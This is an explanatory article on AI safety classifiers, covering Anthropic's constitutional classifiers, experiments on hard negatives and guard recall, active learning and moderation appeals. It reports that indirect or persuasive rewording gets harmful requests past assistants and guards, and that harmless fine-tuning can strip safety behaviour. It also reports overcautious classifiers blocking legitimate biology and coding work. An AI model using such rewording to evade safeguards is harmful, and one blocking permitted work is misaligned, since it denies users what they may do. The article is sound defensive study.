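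A developer could prompt a capable model to judge each conversation instead of training a classifier. Anthropic tested three versions of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One received only instructions, another also wrote out its reasoning, and the third saw 32 labelled examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks than any of them, despite being built from the smaller Haiku model. They also increased refusals the least and added the least compute, 23.7% of what running Claude alone uses.

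The prompted classifier improved as the team added more examples to its prompt. These were hard examples, drawn in equal numbers from harmful and harmless texts that the classifier had misjudged when given only instructions. But each example makes the prompt longer, and even with many more of them, the prompted classifier did not match the fine-tuned one.

The comparison is less fair to the version with instructions alone. Its prompt describes chemical harm in general terms and warns against being overzealous, but omits the lists of permitted and restricted content. The fine-tuned classifiers had learned from thousands of examples based on those lists. The result therefore shows that training on the constitution works better than prompting with a short description of the task, but not how a model would do with the whole constitution in its prompt.

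### Anthropic's classifiers since 2025

Anthropic later acknowledged that the extra refusals frustrated users and reported that bug bounty participants had found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the successor system flags only 0.05% of production traffic, mainly because of design changes that a later section covers.

The rates rose again in 2026, when Anthropic released a model that it considered more dangerous. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.38 points of 2025, because it counts sessions, covers several subjects including cybersecurity, and includes correct flags. A flag also disrupts the user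 less, because the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it.

Biology was the most restricted subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This applied the 2025 paper's feedback loop to a product in use. In Anthropic's tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Users should notice this most with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means.

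Anthropic doesn't report recall before or after the change. It says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Part of the 85% comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic had originally drawn the boundary to include, as a safety margin, requests that were very probably harmless. The classifier was following its constitution when it flagged them. Training on more examples with the old labels would have taught it to keep flagging them, so Anthropic had to decide to allow them first.

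The same caution applies to cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the new cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but the new rules allow users to search for software vulnerabilities, which the old ones restricted. An unknown share of the reduction therefore comes from requests that the old classifier was meant to flag.

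Some harmless requests are still blocked because a harmful request could have the same text. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask identical questions about a virus, and no harmless example can teach a guard to tell which of them is asking. Anthropic uses information about the user in these cases. In 2025, it exempted some users from the classifiers after checking their organisation, compliance with its policies and information security. It now runs verification programmes for security specialists and life scientists. Vetted biologists can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for their field, while research questions from other users still go to a weaker model.

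## When hard negatives cost recall on real harms

Hard negatives can also make a guard miss harm. PIGuard caught fewer attacks when Li and Liu doubled the number of generated sentences in its training data. Astroware's answer guard lost 17 points of recall when its developers relabelled borderline answers as harmless without adding harmful ones. The largest loss was in an experiment where Karne fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new data). Adding 1,350 hard negatives to the new data cut recall from 42% to 4% on harmful requests that the protected assistant would have answered, while lowering the FPR on XSTest only from 13.7% to 9.6%.

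### Requests the assistant answers

Karne's 647 harmful requests come from three public collections, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each request has three versions that differ in explicitness, or how openly they state its aim. The blunt version states the aim outright, the direct version names the action in neutral words, and the indirect version only implies the aim. Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly all the versions that the collections lacked. The same model and Claude Sonnet 5 then checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. On a sample of 100 requests, one human annotator agreed that the versions matched in 97 cases and another agreed in all 100.

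Karne then sent each version to Gemma 4 eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful when measured against the original request, so the softer wording usually drew the same harmful help.

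Flagging a request that Gemma would refuse anyway prevents no harm, so the next table splits each guard's recall on the indirect requests by whether Gemma answered them. Each guard's threshold is again set to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. The last column counts how many of the 344 requests the guard let through in a wording that Gemma answers.

| Guard | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered | Let through, of 344 |
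|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

All four guards do worse on the answered requests, which matter more, than on the refused ones. The gap is small for gpt-oss-safeguard in this table, but on direct wording it caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones. Even with thresholds lowered until they flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, the guards missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. Combining two guards helped little at the same overall false positive rate.

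The assistant and the guards seem to fail together because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by changing Qwen3Guard's internal state without changing the text. He computed the average difference in that state between blunt and indirect versions of half the requests, then added it while the guard read indirect versions of the other half. Among requests Gemma answers, the share the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The experiment covers only one guard and one type of intervention.

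Monitors that read the assistant's internal state have a wider gap than most of the guards. The three in Karne's main comparison caught about two thirds of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and less than a quarter of those it answered. The examples used to build such monitors may be part of the reason. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) rebuilt one of them, Latent Guard, for 15 assistants. The method is supposed to include harmful requests that the assistant answered, but assistants answer almost none of the requests in the standard collections. For 14 of the 15, the assistant had refused at least 95% of the harmful examples, so a monitor built from them cannot separate harm from refusal.

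### Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on different data

Karne next tried to train the dependence on wording out of Qwen3Guard. He used 450 of the 647 requests for training and 197 for testing, with no version of a test request in the training data. He fine-tuned the guard on several datasets, with three random seeds each. Every dataset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows, with rows repeated where one side was smaller. After training, he reset each threshold to flag 1% of the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, none of which he had used in training.

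These are the sets of training data:

- Original wording: the 450 harmful requests as the collections give them, with 1,350 ordinary WildChat prompts as the harmless side.
- Harmful rewrites: all three versions of each harmful request, with the same ordinary prompts.
- Balanced rewrites: the same harmful rewrites, with 450 harmless WildChat prompts that a language model had also written in three versions.
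- OR-Bench added: the first and third sets, each with 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench as hard negatives.
- Matched negatives: the balanced rewrites plus 450 harmless requests that contain alarming words, also in three versions, and a penalty called distillation.

In the results, "answered requests" are the 105 test requests that Gemma answers when they are worded indirectly. The unseen test sets contain only harmful requests. Five of these sets use persuasion, such as appeals to authority or evidence, and the last column gives recall on those five.

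| Training data | Recall on answered requests | FPR on XSTest | Recall on 24 unseen sets | Recall on persuasive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 23.8% | 0.4% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| Original wording | 42.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Original wording, OR-Bench added | 3.5% | 9.6% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Harmful rewrites | 97.8% | 11.2% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Balanced rewrites | 88.9% | 9.4% | 55.3% | 36.1% |
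| Balanced rewrites, OR-Bench added | 91.4% | 8.3% | 44.1% | 3.5% |
| Matched negatives and distillation | 87.6% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 23.4% |

Fine-tuning on the OR-Bench prompts in their original wording left the guard worse at catching indirect harmful requests than if Karne had never fine-tuned it. Every version flags the same share of ordinary chat, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the loss. The fine-tuned guard ranked most indirect harmful requests below the most suspicious 1% of ordinary prompts. It flagged fewer of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, about 24 instead of 34, but even that gain is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap (6.5–13.0% and 9.7–17.7%).

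Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts are indirect, coming close to a harmful subject without asking for harm. Persuasive requests and jailbreak attempts are written in much the same way, but only 14 of the 647 original harmful requests were indirect. Indirect approaches to dangerous subjects therefore appeared in this training set almost entirely under the harmless label, and the guard learned to discount them.

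Adding OR-Bench to the balanced rewrites lowered recall on harmful requests, except those with the kind of indirect wording the rewrites contained. Recall on the answered requests stayed at about 90%, because the harmful rewrites had trained the guard to recognize harmful indirect requests. But recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 4%, and recall on jailbreak attempts and harmful prompts from real users fell from 69% to 44%.

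A developer who had measured recall only on the held-out requests would have missed this loss, which may explain why other work found none. *PIDS-Bench* reports that a neural injection detector flagged 48% of its hand-built harmless prompts, and that hard negatives almost eliminated such false positives with no measurable loss. But it measured the loss on test data from the same distribution as the training data. In Karne's study, that kind of test also showed no loss after he added OR-Bench to the balanced rewrites.

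The original guard flagged only 0.4% of XSTest prompts. Fine-tuning it on harmful requests in their original wording raised the rate to 13.7%, because the harmless training examples contained few alarming words. Fine-tuning therefore created the false positives that the hard negatives were supposed to remove. An operator who is satisfied with a guard's recall could avoid the problem by not fine-tuning it, but the original guard missed 76% of answered requests.

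### Indirect wording as a third feature

The linear classifier described earlier can reproduce this failure once it has a third feature. As before, x₁ is 1 if the text contains an alarming word and x₂ is 1 if its purpose is harmful. Now x₃ is 1 if the wording is indirect. The score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The training data contain a plainly worded harmful text with the word, (1, 1, 0), and a plain harmless text without it, (0, 0, 0). The hard negative is harmless, contains the word and is indirect, like many OR-Bench prompts, so its features are (1, 0, 1). The maximum-margin conditions are

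- w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 for the harmful text,
- b ≤ −1 for the plain harmless text,
- w₁ + w₃ + b ≤ −1 for the hard negative.

The smallest weights have b = −1, which leaves w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2 and w₁ + w₃ ≤ 0. Both constraints hold with equality at the minimum, so w₂ = 2 − w₁ and w₃ = −w₁. The sum of squares is then 2w₁² + (2 − w₁)², which is smallest at w₁ = 2/3, so the weights are (2/3, 4/3, −2/3).

In the two-feature example, the hard negative forced the alarming word's weight to zero. Here the classifier can satisfy the same condition with a smaller weight norm by keeping some weight on the word and cancelling it with a negative weight on indirect wording. An indirect harmful text without the word, (0, 1, 1), then scores 4/3 − 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so the classifier misses it. Before the hard negative was added, the same text scored 0 and lay on the boundary.

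Suppose the developer now adds one indirect harmful text that contains the word, (1, 1, 1). It forms a matched pair with the hard negative, since the two differ only in purpose. Only w₂ can produce the required score difference of at least 2, so w₂ must be at least 2. The smallest weights are then (0, 2, 0), with b = −1, so the classifier no longer penalizes indirect wording.

| Text | Features | Score with the hard negative alone | Score with the matched pair |
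|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direct, with the word | (1, 1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Harmful, direct, without it | (0, 1, 0) | +1/3 | +1 |
| Harmful, indirect, with the word | (1, 1, 1) | +1/3 | +1 |
| Harmful, indirect, without it | (0, 1, 1) | −1/3 | +1 |
| Harmless, direct, with the word | (1, 0, 0) | −1/3 | −1 |
| Harmless, indirect, with the word | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

With the hard negative alone, the classifier gives the same score to indirect harmful text without the word and direct harmless text with it, so no threshold can flag the first and pass the second. Adding the pair lets a threshold separate them, although neither text was in the training data.

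If the developer adds only an indirect harmful text, (0, 1, 1), to the two plain texts, the guard learns the opposite shortcut and treats indirect wording as a sign of harm. The weights become (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), and an indirect harmless text with an alarming word scores +1/3. Karne saw this in the guard trained with harmful rewrites but no harmless ones, which flagged 0.7% of 2,000 held-out harmless prompts in their original wording but 16.1% of the same prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless rewrites reduced the 16.1% to 1.1%. It also lowered recall by nine points on the answered requests and 22 points on persuasive ones, so part of the recall gained from the harmful rewrites came from the shortcut.

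Other guards also depend on how their training data distribute a style between the labels. *When Refusal Looks Safe* compared guards trained on data in which refusals are almost never harmful with two guards trained on Aegis 2.0, whose developers had added more varied kinds of safe answer. The first group was far more likely to wrongly treat a refusal as evidence that an answer was harmless.

WildGuard is evidence that hard negatives need not reduce recall this much. It was trained on thousands of contrast prompts, and at the 1% threshold it flagged none of the harmless XSTest prompts while catching 47% of the answered requests, almost twice Qwen3Guard's share. Its training data had nearly equal numbers of disguised prompts under each label. But WildGuard differs from Qwen3Guard in many other ways, and its contrast prompts follow XSTest's categories, so the comparison does not isolate the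 effect of balance.

### Matched negatives and distillation

Karne's last version adds a different kind of hard negative. A language model wrote harmless requests that contain alarming words, each in indirect, direct and blunt wording, so neither the words nor the directness predicts the label. These negatives alone lowered the false positive rate on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%. Using 1,500 requests instead of 450 made no further difference.

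The training data still needed ordinary harmless prompts. When Karne replaced them with the alarming-word requests, the FPR on XSTest fell to 0.3%, but recall was 40% on answered requests and 18% on the unseen sets. The guard had trained on no everyday text, and it gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score close to 1. To bring the FPR back to 1%, Karne had to set the threshold at 0.9995, above the scores of most harmful requests.

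Distillation brought the FPR on XSTest down further, to 4.8%. The term usually describes training a small model to copy a larger one. Here the model to copy is the guard itself before fine-tuning. On every harmless training text, the loss becomes

L = −ln p(safe) + w · Σ s_k ln(s_k / t_k), summed over the verdicts safe, controversial and unsafe

where s_k is the probability that the fine-tuned guard gives to verdict k, t_k is the probability that the untouched guard gives to it, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two guards agree and grows as they move apart. Karne set w to 1, and values from 0.3 to 10 gave similar results. On harmful texts the guard trains with the ordinary loss only, so its scores there are free to rise.

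Suppose the untouched guard gave a harmless prompt a 0.02 probability of being unsafe, and fine-tuning has raised it to 0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.69 and the distillation penalty adds 1.27, so the correction is much stronger than the label alone would provide. But if the untouched guard wrongly gave the prompt 0.9 and fine-tuning has correctly lowered it to 0.1, the ordinary loss is only 0.11, while the penalty is 1.76 and pulls the score back towards the old mistake. Distillation therefore suits a guard like Qwen3Guard, which started with hardly any false positives on XSTest. For a guard that already flags too much, it would help preserve the errors the developer wants to remove.

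Compared with training on balanced rewrites, matched negatives and distillation halved the false positive rate on XSTest and changed recall on the answered requests by less than the margin of error, but they lowered recall on persuasive requests by 13 points. Raising the threshold of the guard trained on balanced rewrites would have been a worse way to reduce false positives.

| Guard | FPR on ordinary chat | FPR on XSTest | Recall on answered requests | Recall on 24 unseen sets |
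|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1% | 0.4% | 24% | 44% |
| Untouched | 2% | 1.6% | 45% | 53% |
| Untouched | 5% | 8.0% | 62% | 62% |
| Balanced rewrites | 0.5% | 5.8% | 81% | 47% |
| Matched negatives and distillation | 0.5% | 2.5% | 82% | 43% |
| Matched negatives and distillation | 1% | 4.8% | 88% | 52% |

With half the original guard's false positive rate on ordinary chat, the last version catches more than three times as many of the answered requests and about as many of the requests in the unseen sets. However, it still flags more of XSTest than the original guard does. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often an operator's users write harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

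Karne repeated the main steps with Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning on the original wording raised its FPR on XSTest from 1.6% to 37.3%, a much larger increase than for Qwen3Guard. The FPR was 29.6% with balanced rewrites and 13.3% with matched negatives and distillation. Both methods raised recall on answered requests from 5% to 90%. For this guard, matched negatives with distillation also had higher recall on the unseen sets than balanced rewrites, 47.5% against 44.0%.

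The OR-Bench runs were not repeated with Llama Guard 3, so the steepest losses of recall come from one guard and one source of hard negatives. Adding OR-Bench also doubled the number of training steps, with the same 450 harmful requests repeated more often. The extra training is unlikely to be the main cause, since the version with matched negatives trained for just as long and its recall did not collapse. All the requests are single messages in English. Only 105 test requests measure recall on answered requests, though the drop from 42% to 4% is far too large to be chance. Those requests come from the same collections and the same rewriting model as the training data, which probably raises the scores of the versions trained on rewrites. The 24 unseen sets are also less varied than their number suggests, because 21 of them are versions of SORRY-Bench in different wordings, languages or ciphers.

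### Fine-tuning on harmless data alone

Each of Karne's training sets contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If a developer instead fine-tunes a finished guard only on harmless examples to reduce false positives, nothing in the training data pushes scores up, so the simplest way to lower the loss is to classify every input as harmless.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo an assistant's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3 that had resisted every harmful test request. After fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, one version complied with 85.7% of those requests and another with 59.6%. The models' scores on science questions and on a set of news facts fell much less.

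Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report similar damage to guards in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned Granite Guardian, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on 2,000 Alpaca examples, then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by searching its replies for refusal words. Granite Guardian's refusals fell from 17 to zero and WildGuard's from seven to one, while Llama Guard 3's rose from one to three.

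The test looks for refusals, so it is a poor measure of a guard, which is supposed to write a verdict. Before any fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 "refused" one of the 20 prompts, and the keyword search could not classify 18 of its replies, probably because a reply of "unsafe" contains no refusal. After fine-tuning, the search could not classify any of Granite Guardian's replies. Alpaca teaches a model to carry out instructions, so the guard may have stopped writing verdicts, which an operator would notice at once. The internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts had also shrunk to exactly zero, which suggests a broken model more than a lenient one. In a separate test on four public collections, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the effect on WildGuard was smaller, with the rate of successful attacks rising from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues do not report how many harmful prompts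 the guards labelled harmless, or how many harmless ones they flagged.

Their remedy also ties the guard to its earlier self, but through its internal states. Before fine-tuning, they run the guard on 80 prompts, half of them harmful, and find the 32 directions in its internal state that best capture the difference between the two groups. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty:

R = Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h − h₀)‖², summed over the chosen layers and averaged over the 80 prompts

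Here h is the guard's current internal state on a prompt, h₀ is its state before fine-tuning, U picks out the 32 directions, and F gives more weight to the directions in which the guard responds most strongly. The penalty gets stronger when training on the new data conflicts with it. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, and the success rate of attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than where it started. But WildGuard recovered to only four refusals on the 20 prompts, compared with seven originally.

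Alpaca examples are neither hard negatives nor labelled prompts, so this experiment can't show how much recall a guard would lose if a developer fine-tuned it only on harmless prompts labelled "safe". Karne's result with OR-Bench suggests that adding harmful examples isn't enough to protect recall unless they cover the styles of the new harmless examples.

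## Active learning and appeals as sources of new training examples

A developer who writes training examples has to guess which subjects and styles users will bring. Live traffic removes some of the guesswork because it contains the texts that the guard misjudges, but people can label only a small part of it. In active learning, the developer uses the current classifier's scores to choose which texts to label. With appeals, users choose them by objecting to the guard's decisions.

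### Choosing which traffic to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and detailed account of active learning for moderation, based on the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. Harmful content was so rare in OpenAI's traffic that labelling random samples would have wasted most of the effort. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a reviewer would find about four in every 10,000.

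The team repeats a cycle of three steps.

1. Draw a large random sample of live traffic, mask personal information, and score every text with the latest classifier.
2. Choose texts in three ways: at random, at random among those that score above a set level in some category, and among those with a score closest to 0.5.
3. Combine the chosen texts, have people label them, and retrain the classifier with the new labels.

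The random texts keep part of the data in proportion to real traffic. The high-scoring texts include much of the harm that the classifier already recognises, along with its worst false positives. The classifier is least sure about texts that score near 0.5. Any harmless texts in the last two groups are hard negatives, and because users wrote them, they don't carry the style of synthetic training data written by a language model.

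Active learning is worse at finding harmful texts that the classifier confidently passes. A harmful request that is phrased indirectly and scores 0.01 can enter the training data only through the randomly sampled texts, where ordinary prompts vastly outnumber such requests.

To measure the benefit, the team ran the procedure twice, once with all three selection methods and once with random selection alone. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the team scored 500,000 texts from live traffic and labelled about 2,000 of them. The table gives the share of the labelled texts in each category.

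| Category | Random choice | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Threatening hateful content | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Harmless | 96.57% | 59.54% |

At these rates, 2,000 random texts contain about 70 harmful ones, and 2,000 actively chosen texts contain about 800. Active learning also improved accuracy more than random sampling did in every category, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories. The gains for the rarest categories may be imprecise, because the test set had only about 5,500 texts from live traffic, and a random sample of that size would contain only about five texts on self-harm. They don't report false positive rates, so it is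 unclear how many false flags the method removed.

### Phrases the classifier had overfitted

The classifier had also learned some shortcuts from its training data. It could label the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. One of the four harmless examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail.

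To find such phrases, the team took texts from the training data and deleted tokens one by one until the score fell below 0.8. The verdict depended on the fragment that remained. On average, this shortened a text from 722 characters to 16. The team checked the fragments against keyword lists and other companies' classifiers and estimated that about 97% were truly unsafe. Among the rest, they found full stops that raised the score, fragments so long that the classifier had probably memorised the example, and slurs that it handled badly when the letters were spaced out. PIGuard's developers later started with single tokens instead, feeding them to their detector.

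Staff who tried to fool the classifier found more shortcuts. It gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples came from collections of tweets. It also reacted to the word "black" in any sense.

To address this, the team used templates such as "[subject] is selfish" to write examples that were close to matched pairs. The sentence is hateful when the subject is a group of people and harmless when it is an object such as a black blanket. With 69,000 curated synthetic examples, AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. A further experiment tested the effect of adding labelled live traffic.

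| Training data | Hateful content | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.326 | 0.086 |
| With 60,000 labelled live texts as well | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.453 | 0.621 |

The live texts helped far more than the synthetic ones, especially on self-harm. The test texts came from the same traffic as the live ones, which favours the live data, but the classifier also has to judge that traffic in use. Adding synthetic data lowered AUPRC on extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093, and in another test a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

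Human labels also contain mistakes. The team periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They audited some of the examples where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited examples were mislabelled, people relabelled all the disputed examples.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

Active learning produces a sample that does not represent overall traffic. About 40% of the texts OpenAI selected this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those it selected at random. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that this bias is deliberate, because the method seeks out the cases that are hardest for the model. Anyone estimating error rates from these labels has to correct for it.

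The correction counts each labelled item as one over its probability of selection. If reviewers label one in 100 posts from some group, each labelled post stands for 100. With y = 1 for a harmful post and 0 for a harmless one, and π for the probability that reviewers label it, the estimated number of harmful posts is

H = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the labelled posts

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts and its guard flags 1,000. Reviewers then label a random part of each of three groups.

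| Group | Posts | Labelled | Weight (1/π) | Harmful posts found | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 150 | 600 | 400 |
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 50 | 200 | 1,800 |
| All others | 97,000 | 970 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 96,800 |

Without weights, the labels give an FPR of 6.6% (100 of 1,518) and a recall of 74% (150 of 202). With weights, the FPR is 0.4% (400 of 99,000) and recall is 60% (600 of 1,000).

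The weighted recall depends heavily on the two harmful posts in the last group, each of which counts as 100 posts. Finding two is consistent with that group containing anywhere from about 25 to 720 harmful posts, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 73%. Labelling more posts from the last group would narrow this range, but nearly all of them would be harmless.

A developer can use the same weights in training by multiplying each example's loss by 1/π. The scores then reflect how common harm is in real traffic. However, an ordinary harmless post would count 25 times as much as a false positive, which undoes much of the emphasis on hard cases. The developer may prefer to train without the weights and use them only for measurement. Markov and colleagues used weights to increase variety when combining their chosen texts. Each group's weight grew with the square root of its sample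 count, so a group of 10,000 texts would get ten times the weight of a group of 100 instead of a hundred times.

### Later uses of live traffic

Language models now do some of the labelling. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to help write the definitions of its content categories and to label training data for its classifiers, and people reviewed the labels.

When a model supplies the labels, its mistakes can enter the data. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a procedure to limit this in a guard for AI agents. A stronger model judges each live example without seeing the guard's verdict. Independent reviewers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements, since two models can make the same mistake. The developers use the confirmed errors mainly to revise the guard's written definitions, and retrain it less often. They also limit how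 many examples can come from one source, so that a single user can't steer the changes.

*Case as Judge* (2026) avoids retraining. Its moderation system compares each new post with a library of past cases and decides by a vote among those that are similar enough. A batch of logged decisions joins the library only after human moderators have checked a sample and agreed with at least 95% of the labels. This test is weak if the sample is random and harm is rare. If 1% of posts were harmful, a log that labelled every post harmless would pass with 99% agreement. Markov and colleagues had the same problem in their audits, so for each category they checked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 0.5.

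Active learning can also save labelling effort in other fields. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) describes a system that recognises dangers in traffic. The system reached 89% accuracy with 1,054 human labels and 2,946 labels that the model supplied itself, which the paper describes as comparable to training on about 4,000 human labels.

### Appeals as labels

Appeals provide corrected labels only for the flags that users contest. Suppose users of the platform in the example appeal 400 of its 1,000 flags and the platform restores 200 posts. If those decisions are right, it has found 200 false positives. The 600 flags that nobody appealed could all be correct or all be wrong, so the total number of false positives could be anywhere from 200 to 800. The reviewers' random sample of flagged posts gave an estimate of 400, which implies that about 200 false positives were never appealed.

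The weighting formula can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely each user was to appeal. Some users give up because the process is tiresome, and some platforms add steps on purpose. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) describes a process in which users have to answer questions about their case, and moderators never see some of the appeals. People who persist may have stronger cases, or just more time. A harmful post that the guard passed has no flag to appeal, so its probability of appeal is zero, and these appeals contain no information about missed harm.

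Training on restored posts alone would add only harmless labels. Adding the posts whose appeals were rejected as harmful examples would do little to balance them. This argument rests on the logistic loss formula, not on measured results. Suppose the guard gave a score of 0.9 to 400 appealed posts, and that 200 were restored and 200 had their appeals rejected. Each restored post pushes the classifier's bias down with a strength of 0.9, for a total of 180. Each of the others pushes it up with a strength of only 0.1, for a total of 20, because the guard had already classified it correctly. A missed harmful post with a score of 0.1 would push the bias up with a strength of 0.9, but appeals against flags never supply such posts. Training on appeals would therefore probably lower the scores of everything that resembles the restored posts, including harmful posts.

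There seems to be no published test of a moderation classifier retrained on appeals. The closest result is from Astroware's answer guard, which lost recall after one-sided relabelling. Anthropic's loop for adding harmless categories avoids part of this problem because the developers also retrain on harmful data.

Mistaken appeal decisions can also add wrong labels to the training data. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a guard with 395 million parameters lost only 0.81 points of F1 for every 10% of training labels that the researchers randomly corrupted, and it still scored 80.6 with 30% corrupted. A guard this small also takes little compute to retrain in every round. But the experiment doesn't cover errors that all go in one direction, such as harmful posts labeled harmless because moderators restored them by mistake.

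### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The largest official figures on appeals come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain about removed posts, reduced visibility, and suspended accounts or payments. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, and these complaints can reveal harm that moderation missed.

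Article 15 requires platforms and other online intermediaries, except the smallest, to report on their moderation at least once a year. Platforms must give the number of complaints, the reasons for them, the decisions, the median time taken and the number of reversals. Those that use automated moderation must also publish indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Very large platforms must report twice a year. The format breaks the figures down by type of content, member state and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

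In February 2026, the European Commission reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the rules took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Those nearly 50 million reversals could supply training labels. The 30% covers only decisions that users contested, including some made by human moderators, so it is neither an FPR nor the share of all flags that were wrong.

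An error rate based on appeals can understate how often the guard wrongly flags posts. The platform in the example could divide its 200 restored posts by 1,000 flags and publish an error rate of 20%. That counts every unappealed flag as correct, but the rate in the reviewers' sample is 40%. Readers comparing platforms therefore need to know how each one found its errors.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists posts left up as well as posts removed among the disputes it accepts. These bodies handle far fewer cases than the platforms' internal appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts the number they reviewed at just over 1,800.

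Labels from appeals also follow each platform's own rules. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions. A post restored on one platform might break the rules on another, so a developer who pools appeals from several platforms would train on conflicting definitions of harm.

### Complaints about OpenAI's cybersecurity classifier

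Reports from users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether feedback improves a classifier. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it added classifiers for suspicious cybersecurity activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, these send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but it acknowledged that the classifiers could flag legitimate work and asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command.

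Users soon complained on Codex's public issue tracker about flags on login code, a machine-learning competition and routine user-interface work, according to the developer blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 in April with stricter classifiers and warned that some users might find them annoying at first while it tuned them, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 With Expanded Agentic Capabilities*. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) counts at least ten substantial complaints between April and July, many from people who defend systems or run infrastructure. Vaughan's lists of trigger words, such as "token" and "payload", come from users' accounts, and users often don't know which request caused a flag. One user, in the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, asked OpenAI to name at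 least the conversation and the rule involved.

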